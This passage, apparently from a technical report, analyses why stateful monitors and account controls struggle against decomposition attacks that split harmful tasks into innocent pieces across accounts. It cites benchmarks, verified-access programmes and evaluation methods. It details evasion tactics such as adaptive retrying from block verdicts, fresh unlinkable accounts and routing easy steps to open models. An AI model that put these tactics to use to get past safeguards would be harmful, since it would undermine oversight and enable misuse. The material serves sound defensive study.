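This formula, like the one for a single answer, assumes that tries are independent and have a constant chance of passing, so it doesn't cover monitors that keep a record of blocked requests. The limit in the previous table does cover them, but it assumes that honest users who retry look exactly like attackers who retry.

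An attacker can also use the verdicts to choose what to send next. Sun and colleagues simulated this with a standard learning algorithm whose only feedback was whether each of its requests was allowed or blocked. Across 3,072 settings, an attacker that always presented its requests the same way had a median success rate of 47.2% with one try per piece. The learning attacker reached 99.4%, compared with 99.8% for an attacker that knew every pass rate in advance. The learning attacker first trained on 20 groups of tasks set aside for practice, so the limit of one try per piece applied only to the final attack.

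The same verdicts give the monitor no comparable information, because its records don't show whether a blocked request came from an attacker or a camper.

### Ten policies under two caps

To find out how close real monitors come to these limits, Sun and colleagues began with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks that run only on a local test machine. They used nine to develop the procedure and screened the other 491. A task qualified if it met their definition of a decomposition attack and the answers could be assembled into a working program. Automatic tests checked every piece and the assembled program, and 262 tasks qualified. The main benchmark consists of the 91 tasks with at least ten matched controls for every piece.

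Language models wrote the matched controls by placing the same programming need in a harmless setting. A control counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The evaluation also included ordinary requests unrelated to the tasks, mostly from WildChat.

The researchers set each policy's threshold on separate tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. They then applied the same thresholds to 20 further families of related tasks, and to 11 new families that they had not used to build or tune the defences. The attacker had one try per piece.

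| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched controls blocked | Attack success, new families | Matched controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word and character patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model that reads one request | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Online clustering, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
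| Sequential monitor, adapted | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Judge that compares requests with descriptions of the tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
| Ledger monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching with known pieces, plus a running record | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

All ten stayed within the cap on ordinary requests. Among those that also stayed within the 1% cap on matched controls, the best result was 97.6% attack success in the main test and 99.0% on the new families.

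For the last policy, the researchers labeled each request with the exact piece it provided, which is information no real monitor has. The policy stopped every attack, but only by blocking more than a fifth of the matched controls. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group instead, it blocked no controls, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded. For comparison, the researchers calculated that a monitor with information about who was pooling the answers would stop every attack without blocking any honest requests.

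The scores behind the real policies confirm that the missing information is about the people making the requests. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for the benchmark's pieces from ordinary requests very well, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but they hardly separated attackers' requests from honest requests for the same help. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median policy blocked attack requests 1.03 times as often as matched controls.

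The thresholds also transferred badly to the new families. The adapted sequential monitor, tuned to block no more than 1% of matched controls, blocked 64.73% of them. After the thresholds were reset for those families, 96.3% of attacks still succeeded under the best policy within the 1% cap, and no real policy stopped every attack without blocking about 65% of the controls.

In a separate replay, two of the simpler policies worked against a single try while staying within the 1% cap. The word-pattern policy held attack success to 8.75% on average, and the policy that matched known pieces held it to zero. When attackers could retry once, their success rose to about 99% against both.

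### How far the result reaches

The two-worlds argument is a proof, so there is little to dispute within its assumptions. It is less certain how closely real attackers and honest users match those assumptions, and the experiments can't settle this because they were designed to satisfy them. For each piece, the researchers rotated which of the interchangeable requests was assigned to the attacker, so that each was assigned about equally often. This keeps a defence from succeeding by recognising the style of one text generator, but it also removes any real difference in wording between people who are assembling an attack and people who aren't.

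Such differences may well exist, including the shared traces that Brown and colleagues look for. Xu's bound indicates how much a difference could help, but nobody has measured the total variation distance between real attackers and their matched controls.

The requests from honest users are also constructed. A language model can invent a harmless reason for almost any programming request, even if nobody sends such a request in practice. Choosing only tasks with at least ten controls for every piece leaves out tasks with a piece that is hard to place in a harmless setting. If real users never need one of the essential pieces, a service can block it without affecting them, and the limit on protection no longer applies to that task.

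The tests of monitors built by others are weaker evidence than the theory. Sun and colleagues adapted the monitors to read only requests, although some of the originals also use answers or tool activity. The four language-model judges all used the same model with 2 billion parameters and read at most the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched control opened with background text, typically about 1,900 characters long, so the judges read none of the actual request in 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the main test. When the researchers later removed this background, the judges still could not separate the original attack requests from the controls, but the attack success rates in the table come from the shortened texts. A larger judge that read whole requests might do better than these four, but it would still face the limit that applies to the policy with exact knowledge.

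TwinGate was similarly limited because its encoders received only 64 tokens of requests that were typically more than 1,300 tokens long. With a 512-token window it recognised the pieces better, but it still blocked nothing within the two caps. Nearly every request was almost identical to an earlier one in its history, so no threshold separated them.

Whether refusing 22% or 25% of matched controls is too much depends on how much of a service's traffic they make up. In one of the replays on the new families, they made up 0.061% of benign requests. At that share, the policy with exact knowledge would stop every attack in the benchmark while refusing about 0.0155% of all benign requests, or 155 in a million. Sun and colleagues prefer to report the refusal rate among matched controls, because adding unrelated traffic lowers any policy's overall rate without changing whom it blocks. But an operator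 that wants to prevent a few catastrophic outcomes might reasonably accept 155 mistaken refusals per million benign requests. The people refused would mostly be doing the same kind of legitimate work, so each of them might be refused often.

There are no public data on how many attackers pool answers across accounts, how many honest users ask for the same pieces, or what a new account costs. The percentages therefore apply only under the stated conditions and aren't estimates for any existing service. The researchers screened the tasks and answered the requests using commercial models as they were on 30 July 2026, and those models could change without notice.

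### Where stateful monitors still work

Monitors do better when they have evidence that requests belong together. The clearest case is a single conversation or agent run, where the record already contains the whole attack, as in the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues used, and nobody has to guess who receives the answers. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught all 29 attempts by testers to split a task within one conversation. In another of their experiments, an ordinary monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught attacks spread over many accounts only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack.

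Clustering across accounts still helps when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence. A break-in by an AI agent leaves enough, but a few short questions may not. Brown and colleagues say that clustering does not solve the problem, and that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still get some of the task done.

The TwinGate paper, which has the same lead author, seems to contradict the later study most directly. Giving the attacker more attempts hardly raised its success rate, even when the attacker had the defence's weights. The results may differ because TwinGate's memory of failed attempts makes later ones harder, and because its test had no matched controls, so it could block anything close to a known attack without blocking many honest users. The result is relevant to a service that guards against goals whose pieces hardly anyone else requests.

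The later study found similar results. When the new task families had only one matched control for each attack request, the adapted sequential monitor held attack success to 39.8% with one try and 84.2% with five. With more than eleven controls for each attack request, no policy within the caps got attack success below 99.4%, even against a single try. A builder can therefore learn a good deal about how well a filter can protect against a given goal by finding the essential piece that the fewest honest users ask for and estimating how many such users there are.

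## Identity checks, retry limits and restricted access

When an attacker and an honest user type the same words, a service needs other evidence to tell them apart. Sun and colleagues name three sources: a reliable link between accounts and people, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. In practice, services draw on these through half a dozen measures.

| Measure | What an attacker can no longer assume | Cost to honest users | How it fails |
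|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person can pose as many strangers | They hand over documents, and people without accepted papers can't join | Several people cooperate, or someone steals a verified account |
| Payment or deposit | New accounts are free | Everyone pays | A well-funded attacker pays too |
| Reputation | A new account gets the same answers as an old one | Newcomers get more refusals | Attackers prepare accounts early or take over old ones |
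| Retry limit | A blocked request can go in again until it passes | They have fewer chances to rephrase a harmless request | More accounts bring more tries |
| Delayed penalty | A ban shows which request gave the account away | They can't tell what a late ban was for | The attacker finishes first |
| Narrower tool permissions | The service will carry out the steps as well as explain them | They approve more steps or do them by hand | The attacker uses other tools |

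The measures depend on one another. A retry limit, for instance, does little without identity checks. Identity checks also help a stateful monitor group requests by person, but they don't reveal what that person wants. If seven verified colleagues ask one question each, they still appear unrelated.

If a service closes an account right after blocking a request, the attacker learns which request caused the closure. Closing many accounts together a week later hides the cause, but those accounts keep receiving answers until then. The service could apply a stricter filter to them during that week. OpenAI already has a stricter filter for accounts it rates as higher risk, and its Astra model refuses them a broader range of cybersecurity help.

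Tool permissions matter mainly for agents. If the agent used in the 2025 espionage campaign had been able to read code but not connect to outside machines, the attackers would have had to carry out the break-ins themselves. But the same restriction would make the agent nearly useless to an administrator who has forty servers to update.

### What a task costs in accounts

Suppose a task needs *n* pieces, the service blocks each request for a piece with probability *p*, and the attacker retries until every piece gets through. If the tries are independent, the average number of blocks along the way is

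*n* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The attacker starts with one account and buys another each time the service closes one. The table is for an attack split into seven pieces and a service that closes an account after three blocks. The invented prices are $20 for an account that needs only a payment card and $500 for one that needs somebody else's verified identity. The last column shows how many honest users would lose their accounts after sending 20 requests of the same kind, if the service can't tell these users from the attacker.

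| Requests blocked | Average blocks | Average accounts | Cost at $20 | Cost at $500 | Honest accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 1.0 | $20 | $500 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.05 | $21 | $527 | 32% |
| 50% | 7 | 3.0 | $60 | $1,500 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 63 | 21.7 | $433 | $10,833 | over 99.9% |

Closing accounts is a poor defense against a careful decomposition. At a block rate of 1%, the attacker almost always finishes with the first account. The service can make the attacker use more accounts only by blocking so many requests that it also closes the account of nearly every honest user who does this kind of work.

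A retry limit works better against someone who tries variants of one openly harmful request. If one variant in 100 gets through, the attacker is blocked 99 times on average before succeeding and needs about 34 accounts, which cost roughly $670 or $16,800 in total, depending on the price per account. Honest users rarely send anything similar, so few of them lose an account.

A price per account also helps when the service monitors each account's history. The attacker then needs seven accounts to keep the seven pieces apart, even if the service never blocks anything, and those accounts cost $140 or $3,500 in total. Without the monitoring, the attacker could send all seven pieces from one account.

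An identity check is usually better than a comparable fee, because a fee charges attackers and honest users the same amount per account. An identity check takes an honest person with a passport a few minutes, but the attacker has to find six more people. Neither measure would have been a real obstacle to a state-backed group like the one behind the espionage campaign, for which $3,500 is a trivial sum.

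### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

A service can refuse sensitive help to the general public but give it to people who show they need it, so honest professionals wait for approval instead of being refused permanently. AI companies have done this most visibly in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

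OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individual defenders in February 2026, under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. The current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and research into new vulnerabilities, and only approved organisations can apply.

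When OpenAI announced the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it planned to give the model's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue users. By the end of November, the second step was only partly complete. According to OpenAI's help page, Astra kept its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval for everyone.

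OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more specialised model on 5 November. Using it requires separate approval on top of Red. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* lists the conditions. Organisations need managed devices, multi-factor authentication and minimal permissions for each user. Individual researchers can join only by invitation, after identity checks, a legal attestation and the purchase of a physical security key. By default, the API accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

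Approval reduces refusals but doesn't remove every safeguard, and the reduction applies only after both an administrator and the user turn it on. A paid contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI also forbids customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for outsiders. Without that rule, one verified account could serve any number of unverified people.

Anthropic reorganised its own exemptions into three tiers on 6 October 2026, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains.

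| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis | Authorised penetration tests | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; reviewed with the US government |

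Individuals show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team access must also confirm that they run background checks and control outbound network traffic. If an organisation exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's API console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users falls again. Customers who use Claude through Google's Agent Platform can also join if they link their project and turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

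Several of the rules address stolen access. Organisations must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the Defense tier no longer allows static or long-lived keys. Under the seven-day rule, the attacker who used a company's stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could steal the replacement too.

Anthropic comes close to controlling how people use Claude's answers in work done for clients. A security firm with separate approval may use Claude for a client, but the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, not the model's raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model directly don't yet qualify. These rules make it harder to pool answers through a middleman, but they don't stop a verified employee from copying an answer and sending it to a friend.

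The requirements are harder for small firms and individuals to meet. A large bank can produce an audit certificate, while a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. An independent researcher can't get Red Team access at all. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares the scheme with the checks that banks run on customers. Banks learn what a customer normally does so that they can spot anything unusual. Penetration testers most need the exemption, but their normal work looks like an attack, so this kind of baseline is least useful for them.

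People outside the profession, such as a student whose harmless programming question resembles a piece of an attack, cannot apply for verified access. Verified access therefore reduces the harm to honest users from blocking a piece only when most of those users are professionals whom a company can recognise.

### Bans and replacement accounts

AI companies close accounts in large numbers. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, a November 2026 news report, OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over attempts to copy its models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts for the same reason, often within two hours of the start of a copying campaign.

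Two hours is fast enough to interrupt a campaign of that size, but someone with seven questions could be finished in ten minutes.

Bans are also much less effective if replacement accounts are cheap. Anthropic found that people set up fraudulent accounts most often through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification for all three. In the example, this corresponds to raising the price of the cheapest accounts. It also means extra checks for the students and new companies that those programmes are meant to serve.

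Stricter controls at one company may also send attackers to another. Anonymous sources in the IBTimes UK article claimed that Anthropic's tighter defences had pushed Chinese AI companies towards OpenAI's models. Nobody has published logs that would confirm this, but attackers have a clear incentive to switch to a provider with looser controls.

### Sharing warnings between companies

Some attackers already spread their work over several services. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that they may use different AI models at different points.

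OpenAI and Anthropic already share technical indicators with other AI companies, and there are plans for more formal sharing. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, intends to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would combine intelligence from different sources.

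Competition law is the most common legal objection, since rivals that meet to discuss safety could also agree to shut out newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC): "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." The usual reply is that companies don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said similarly that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information carried little antitrust risk. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan.

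The 2014 statement covers technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but it doesn't give the same assurance about sharing information on prices, customers or business plans. It easily covers a list of suspicious network addresses, and much less clearly covers the pooled customer requests that companies would need to find a decomposed task. The sharing that is most clearly legal therefore helps after one company has caught somebody, but does little to detect a task that no company has noticed.

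The privacy objection is harder to answer because sharing sends people's data to companies they never dealt with, and one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out of every major service. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing only confirmed cases, deleting entries after a fixed period, and reviewing an account after an outside warning instead of banning it automatically.

Hashing the shared values gives limited protection. IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so anyone can hash them all and look up the matches. Private set intersection is a better cryptographic method, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. But it finds only exact matches, such as identical card numbers, so it can't link two differently worded pieces of the same task.

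Companies also need a common way to rate how serious a problem is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for methods that bypass safeguards. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, each method gets zero to three points for capability gain, for the range of uses, and for ease of deployment and discovery. Capability gain counts most, and a method scores zero on it if attackers could already get everything it provides from other tools or models.

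### What open models leave to withhold

Those other models include open-weight models, which anybody can download and run on their own computer. Someone who does this has no account to lose and no retry limit. They can remove the model's trained refusals, and no company receives a record of what they ask. Every measure described so far applies only to people who need a provider's service.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If that held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in early September 2026, a comparable open model would appear around the start of 2027. After that, restrictions on Astra would keep little from an attacker with the skill and hardware to run the open model. The estimate is for models in general, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a specific dangerous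 skill. Running a large open model requires expensive hardware, although people can rent it.

A provider can therefore withhold only the help that is unique to the newest closed models, and only for a matter of months. The definition of a decomposition attack already reflects this limit, because it covers only goals that the attacker's own model can't reach alone. Goals drop out of the definition as open models improve, and more capable closed models bring new ones in. An attacker may also do the easy parts with an open model and send only the hardest questions to a provider. A builder should guard those questions most closely, since blocking the easy ones would inconvenience honest users and hardly slow the attacker at all.

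The benefit of a few months' delay depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the time to repair software. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays OpenAI's claim that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and that the browser's maintainers have patched them. Attackers who later find the same flaws with an open model can't exploit them in an updated browser. There is no equivalent patch for knowledge about a pathogen, so a delay helps only if governments and laboratories use it to prepare.

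Providers can somewhat affect how long the delay lasts, because open models can catch up by learning from closed ones. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another's answers can pick up its capabilities without its safeguards. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% with the updated safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. If similar results hold in ordinary use, account checks and bans might help more by slowing the copying of models than by stopping individual decomposed tasks.

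Restrictions can also outlast their purpose. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. They have a point once open models can do the same work, because attackers then have the capability while defenders still have to apply for access. A company that restricts a capability should set a date to test whether open models have caught up, and relax the restriction if they have.

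## Testing a filter against decomposed inputs

A builder who combines classifiers, monitors and account rules still has to test what the combination stops. Results from other services are a poor guide, because a threshold that blocks few honest requests on one set of tasks can block most of them on another.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. State the harm and the unit over which to count it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends turning a usage policy into a requirement that names the people the safeguards should stop. For the robot, it might be that nobody without training in electronics gets a complete design within a month. The unit can be a request, a conversation, an account or a campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one goal. If a monitor blocks one request in a seven-part campaign, its recall is 14% by request and 100% by campaign,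 and the attacker may still finish on a second try.
2. State what the testers may see and how often they may retry. This covers refusal messages, scores, copies of the classifiers, the number of accounts and the number of tries per piece.
3. Build the harmful tasks together with matched controls. Check that each task meets the definition of a decomposition attack and that the pieces combine into a working result. Add ordinary traffic as a separate group.
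4. Fix the thresholds on separate data, and keep related tasks together when splitting it. In their study of unlinkable accounts, Sun and colleagues used 30 families of tasks to train the defences, 20 to train the attacker, 12 to set thresholds and 20 for the final test. When a policy exceeded its cap in the final test, they reported the excess and left the threshold alone.
5. Measure the whole filter with every stage running. Count the tasks that attackers complete, the matched controls and ordinary requests that the filter blocks, and how early the first flag comes, for example relative to the harm window. Vary the surrounding traffic too, because it affects monitors that compare accounts. To test their clustering monitor, Brown and colleagues drew new background traffic five times for 50 attack tasks.
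6. Let the testers adapt. They study the verdicts, change their approach and try again, up to the limit set in step 2. Record their success after one try, two tries and so on.
7. Report the results with the conditions behind them, including any cap that the filter exceeded.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches nine. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 benign conversations. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore nine out of about 1,009, or 0.9%.

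| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

With automatic blocking at a 0.1% rate, the service refuses about 111 honest conversations for every harmful one it stops. If the errors were independent, a person who has one conversation a day would have about a 31% chance of being mistakenly blocked at least once in a year. That may be tolerable if the harm is very serious and each block refuses only one conversation and can be appealed, but it would be hard to defend if each flag closed an account.

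Human review is easier on users but takes a lot of work. At five minutes per flag, 1,009 flags take 84 hours, or about eleven reviewers working eight-hour days. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly confirm 1% of the benign ones, they confirm about eight harmful conversations and ten benign ones, a precision of 45%. That justifies a closer investigation but not an automatic ban. Even this precision is optimistic for decomposed tasks unless reviewers can read the related requests.

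Raising recall to 100% would add one correct flag a day, while lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false flags. A builder whose reviewers can't keep up should therefore work on false positives first.

Precision also depends on the share of harmful conversations in the test. On 500 harmful and 500 benign conversations, the same monitor would produce 450 correct flags and, on average, 0.5 false ones, so its precision would be 99.9%.

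Establishing a low false-positive rate takes a large sample. If a monitor flags none of *n* benign conversations, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 benign conversations with no flags, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

Harmful tasks are usually much scarcer. A monitor that catches 45 of 50 harmful tasks has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be from about 78% to 97%. Small counts create the same uncertainty in Anthropic's bug bounty results.

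### Questions that only a guarded model can answer

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes two faults in older test sets. Some tasks are so easy that a weak open model can do them, so an attacker gains nothing from using the guarded model. Others don't trigger refusals. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a common test of hazardous knowledge, so WMDP can't be used to measure whether a safeguard holds.

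The researchers' own method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), is meant to find questions with neither fault. A language model wrote 4,800 candidates based on WMDP questions, and they filtered these in three rounds.

- Several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042.
- A safety-trained model had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
- Weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

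The researchers also kept some cybersecurity questions. The last round removed about 96% of the remaining biology questions. Guessing among four options would have removed only about 37%, so the weak models could evidently answer most of what the safety-trained model refused.

BSD measures misuse uplift, which is the attacker's success rate with the guarded model's help minus the weak model's success rate on its own. Decomposition produced substantial uplift. With GPT-5, for example, attackers answered 50.6% of the biology questions correctly by decomposing them, compared with 1.3% by asking directly. On questions that a model was willing to answer, decomposition did worse than a direct request, so the extra calls to the model don't explain the gain by themselves.

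The benchmark also tests monitors. Llama Guard 3, a guard model that judged the parts one at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 for separating parts of refused questions from parts of WMDP questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. A stateful monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests and judged them together. This raised AUC from 0.71 for separate requests to 0.86 for users with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained guard model. Precision fell when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

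These results assume that the service can trace all of a person's requests to one account. BSD also has no matched controls. Each part gets the label of the question it came from, so two requests for the same fact can have opposite labels. An answer counts as correct if strong models agreed on it, which is weaker evidence than an expert's confirmation. With only 50 biology questions, a result near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. It is also unclear whether choosing the right option would help with a real attack.

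### Tasks that an agent carries out

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests agents in a simulated workplace with a database, a code platform, file storage and chat. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a graph of steps in which no single step completes the harm. Tasks from older test sets may not divide naturally, so a poor result for the attacker may only mean that the task was badly split.

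A language model divided each DecompBench task into three to nine parts, six on average. Three guard models not used to build DecompBench each rated between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts benign. A guard with an independent 3% chance of flagging each part would flag at least one part in about 17% of six-part tasks (1 − 0.97⁶).

Seven agents received each task whole and then in parts, with the conversation history cleared between parts. A divided task counted as refused if the agent refused any part of it. Six agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the divided ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused less than a quarter of the tasks even when it received them whole.

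A task counted as complete only if it passed every checkpoint, such as a check that a particular row had appeared in the database. Fixed rules decided about three quarters of the checkpoints, and a language model helped decide the rest. In a sample of 150, the model's judgements matched those of one of the researchers 91% of the time.

Most failures on divided tasks happened because the agent tried the task and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attributed to overthinking. An assessor who looked only at completion rates could mistake this for better protection. To check that the tasks were hard enough, the researchers also ran a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of the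 tasks even though it never refused.

DecompBench has no benign tasks, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. It mainly tests the agents' own refusals and leaves defences that combine evidence across accounts to later work. Clearing the history simulates a change of account, but all the parts of a task still act on the same files and databases, so whoever runs those systems could use them to link the parts. This would be impossible if the attacker combined the answers elsewhere. A full run on the divided tasks takes about 36 hours per model, so repeated testing with an adapting attacker would be slow.

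### A template that gave the answer away

Neither benchmark has matched controls, and adding them can introduce a different fault. Sun and colleagues' controls all opened with the same 162 characters, which appeared in none of the original attack requests. These characters began the background text that most of their judges read instead of the request itself. The researchers measured how well each monitor's score separated the original attack requests from the controls, then deleted the background text and measured again.

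| Monitor | AUC with shared text | AUC after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Word and character patterns | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Matching with known pieces | 0.9999 | 0.512 |
| Online clustering, adapted | 0.998 | 0.502 |
| Sequential monitor, adapted | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| Judge that compares requests with task descriptions | 0.972 | 0.519 |

A simple word-pattern monitor separated attackers from honest users with an AUC of 0.9999, but only by recognising the template that opened the honest users' requests. A rule that allowed every request with that opening would have done as well in the test and been useless in practice, since no real user starts a request that way. After the opening was deleted, all five monitors performed close to chance.

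Because Sun's team rotated the attacker's requests, this fault did not determine their main results. Other dataset builders can check for it by giving a crude classifier only the first 100 characters of each request, or only its length. If the classifier separates attacks from controls, the data need fixing before anyone tests a monitor on them.

The choice of text generator can have a similar effect. The word-pattern monitor gave lower suspicion scores to requests written by the attacker's model than to those written by the commercial model that had produced most of the controls (AUC 0.265, where 0.5 would mean no difference). A test should therefore use the same generators, in the same proportions, for attack requests and controls.

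### What a report on a stateful monitor should include

Sun and colleagues ask anyone who claims success for a stateful defence to report four things.

- The unit over which evidence accumulates, such as a conversation, an account, a cluster of similar requests or all traffic.
- Why that unit tracks the sharing of answers, given that accounts and people don't always match.
- What happens after a block, including whether the user can rephrase the request and whether the blocked attempt stays on record.
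- What a new identity costs, in money, time or documents.

The per-user monitor in BSD uses the account as its unit, which tracks sharing because the test assumes one person per account. After the monitor flags an account, the service refuses all further requests from it. None of the simulated users opens a second account, so the test doesn't account for the price of a new one. The AUC of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on a service where replacement accounts cost a few dollars.

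The same report should give the block rate on matched controls. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends separate results for each major form of deployment. A company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their access tiers. GovAI notes that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and don't cover access controls and monitoring after release, which provide much of the defence against decomposition.

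### From test results to a decision

A company needs more than a recall figure to decide whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute advises developers to combine their evidence with a plan for regular retesting, then explain in writing why the safeguards meet the stated requirements and will continue to meet them. It also recommends having outsiders gather or review the evidence.

This justification can take the form of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the definition from a British defence standard, in which a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the argument needs a measure of how well the safeguards work and a threshold for the level of risk in question.

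Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the process for a hypothetical developer.

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered over time.
2. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for other weaknesses. They keep their accounts, but each ban adds to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If someone works for ten hours and incurs three bans, and a new account takes four hours, the recorded time is 22 hours.
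3. An uplift model converts these hours into risk. It combines the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work with estimates of how long people would persist.
4. The developer compares the expected harm with and without the AI assistant, and releases the assistant only if the increase is below a threshold.

Suppose the model predicts 1 successful attack per century without the assistant, 5 with an unguarded version and 1.2 with a safeguarded version. The safeguarded assistant would then add 0.2 attacks per century, so the developer could release it if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.1. Real estimates would be very uncertain, because they depend partly on experts' guesses about how many people would try and when they would give up.

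Testing continues after release, and the developer has to act before the estimated risk reaches the threshold. In the example, the developer has a month to make changes, so the estimate has to cover the worst that could happen in that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

The red-teamers may submit any input that gets them the information, including pieces of a decomposed request. The results will reflect decomposition only if some red-teamers try it and the graders judge the combined answer. If every piece passes on the first try, the recorded time is short and account bans don't lengthen it.

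The example covers novices with less than $30,000, not state-backed groups. Its main claim limits only harm, so a filter that refused every request would satisfy it. A developer who adopts the method should also limit the share of matched controls that the filter may block.

### Warning signs in a test report

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| High precision, with no mention of how rare harmful cases were | The test had far more harmful cases than real traffic has |
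| No false flags among a few hundred benign cases | The sample is too small; with 300 cases the true rate could be 1% |
| Recall for single requests only | Attackers may still complete their tasks |
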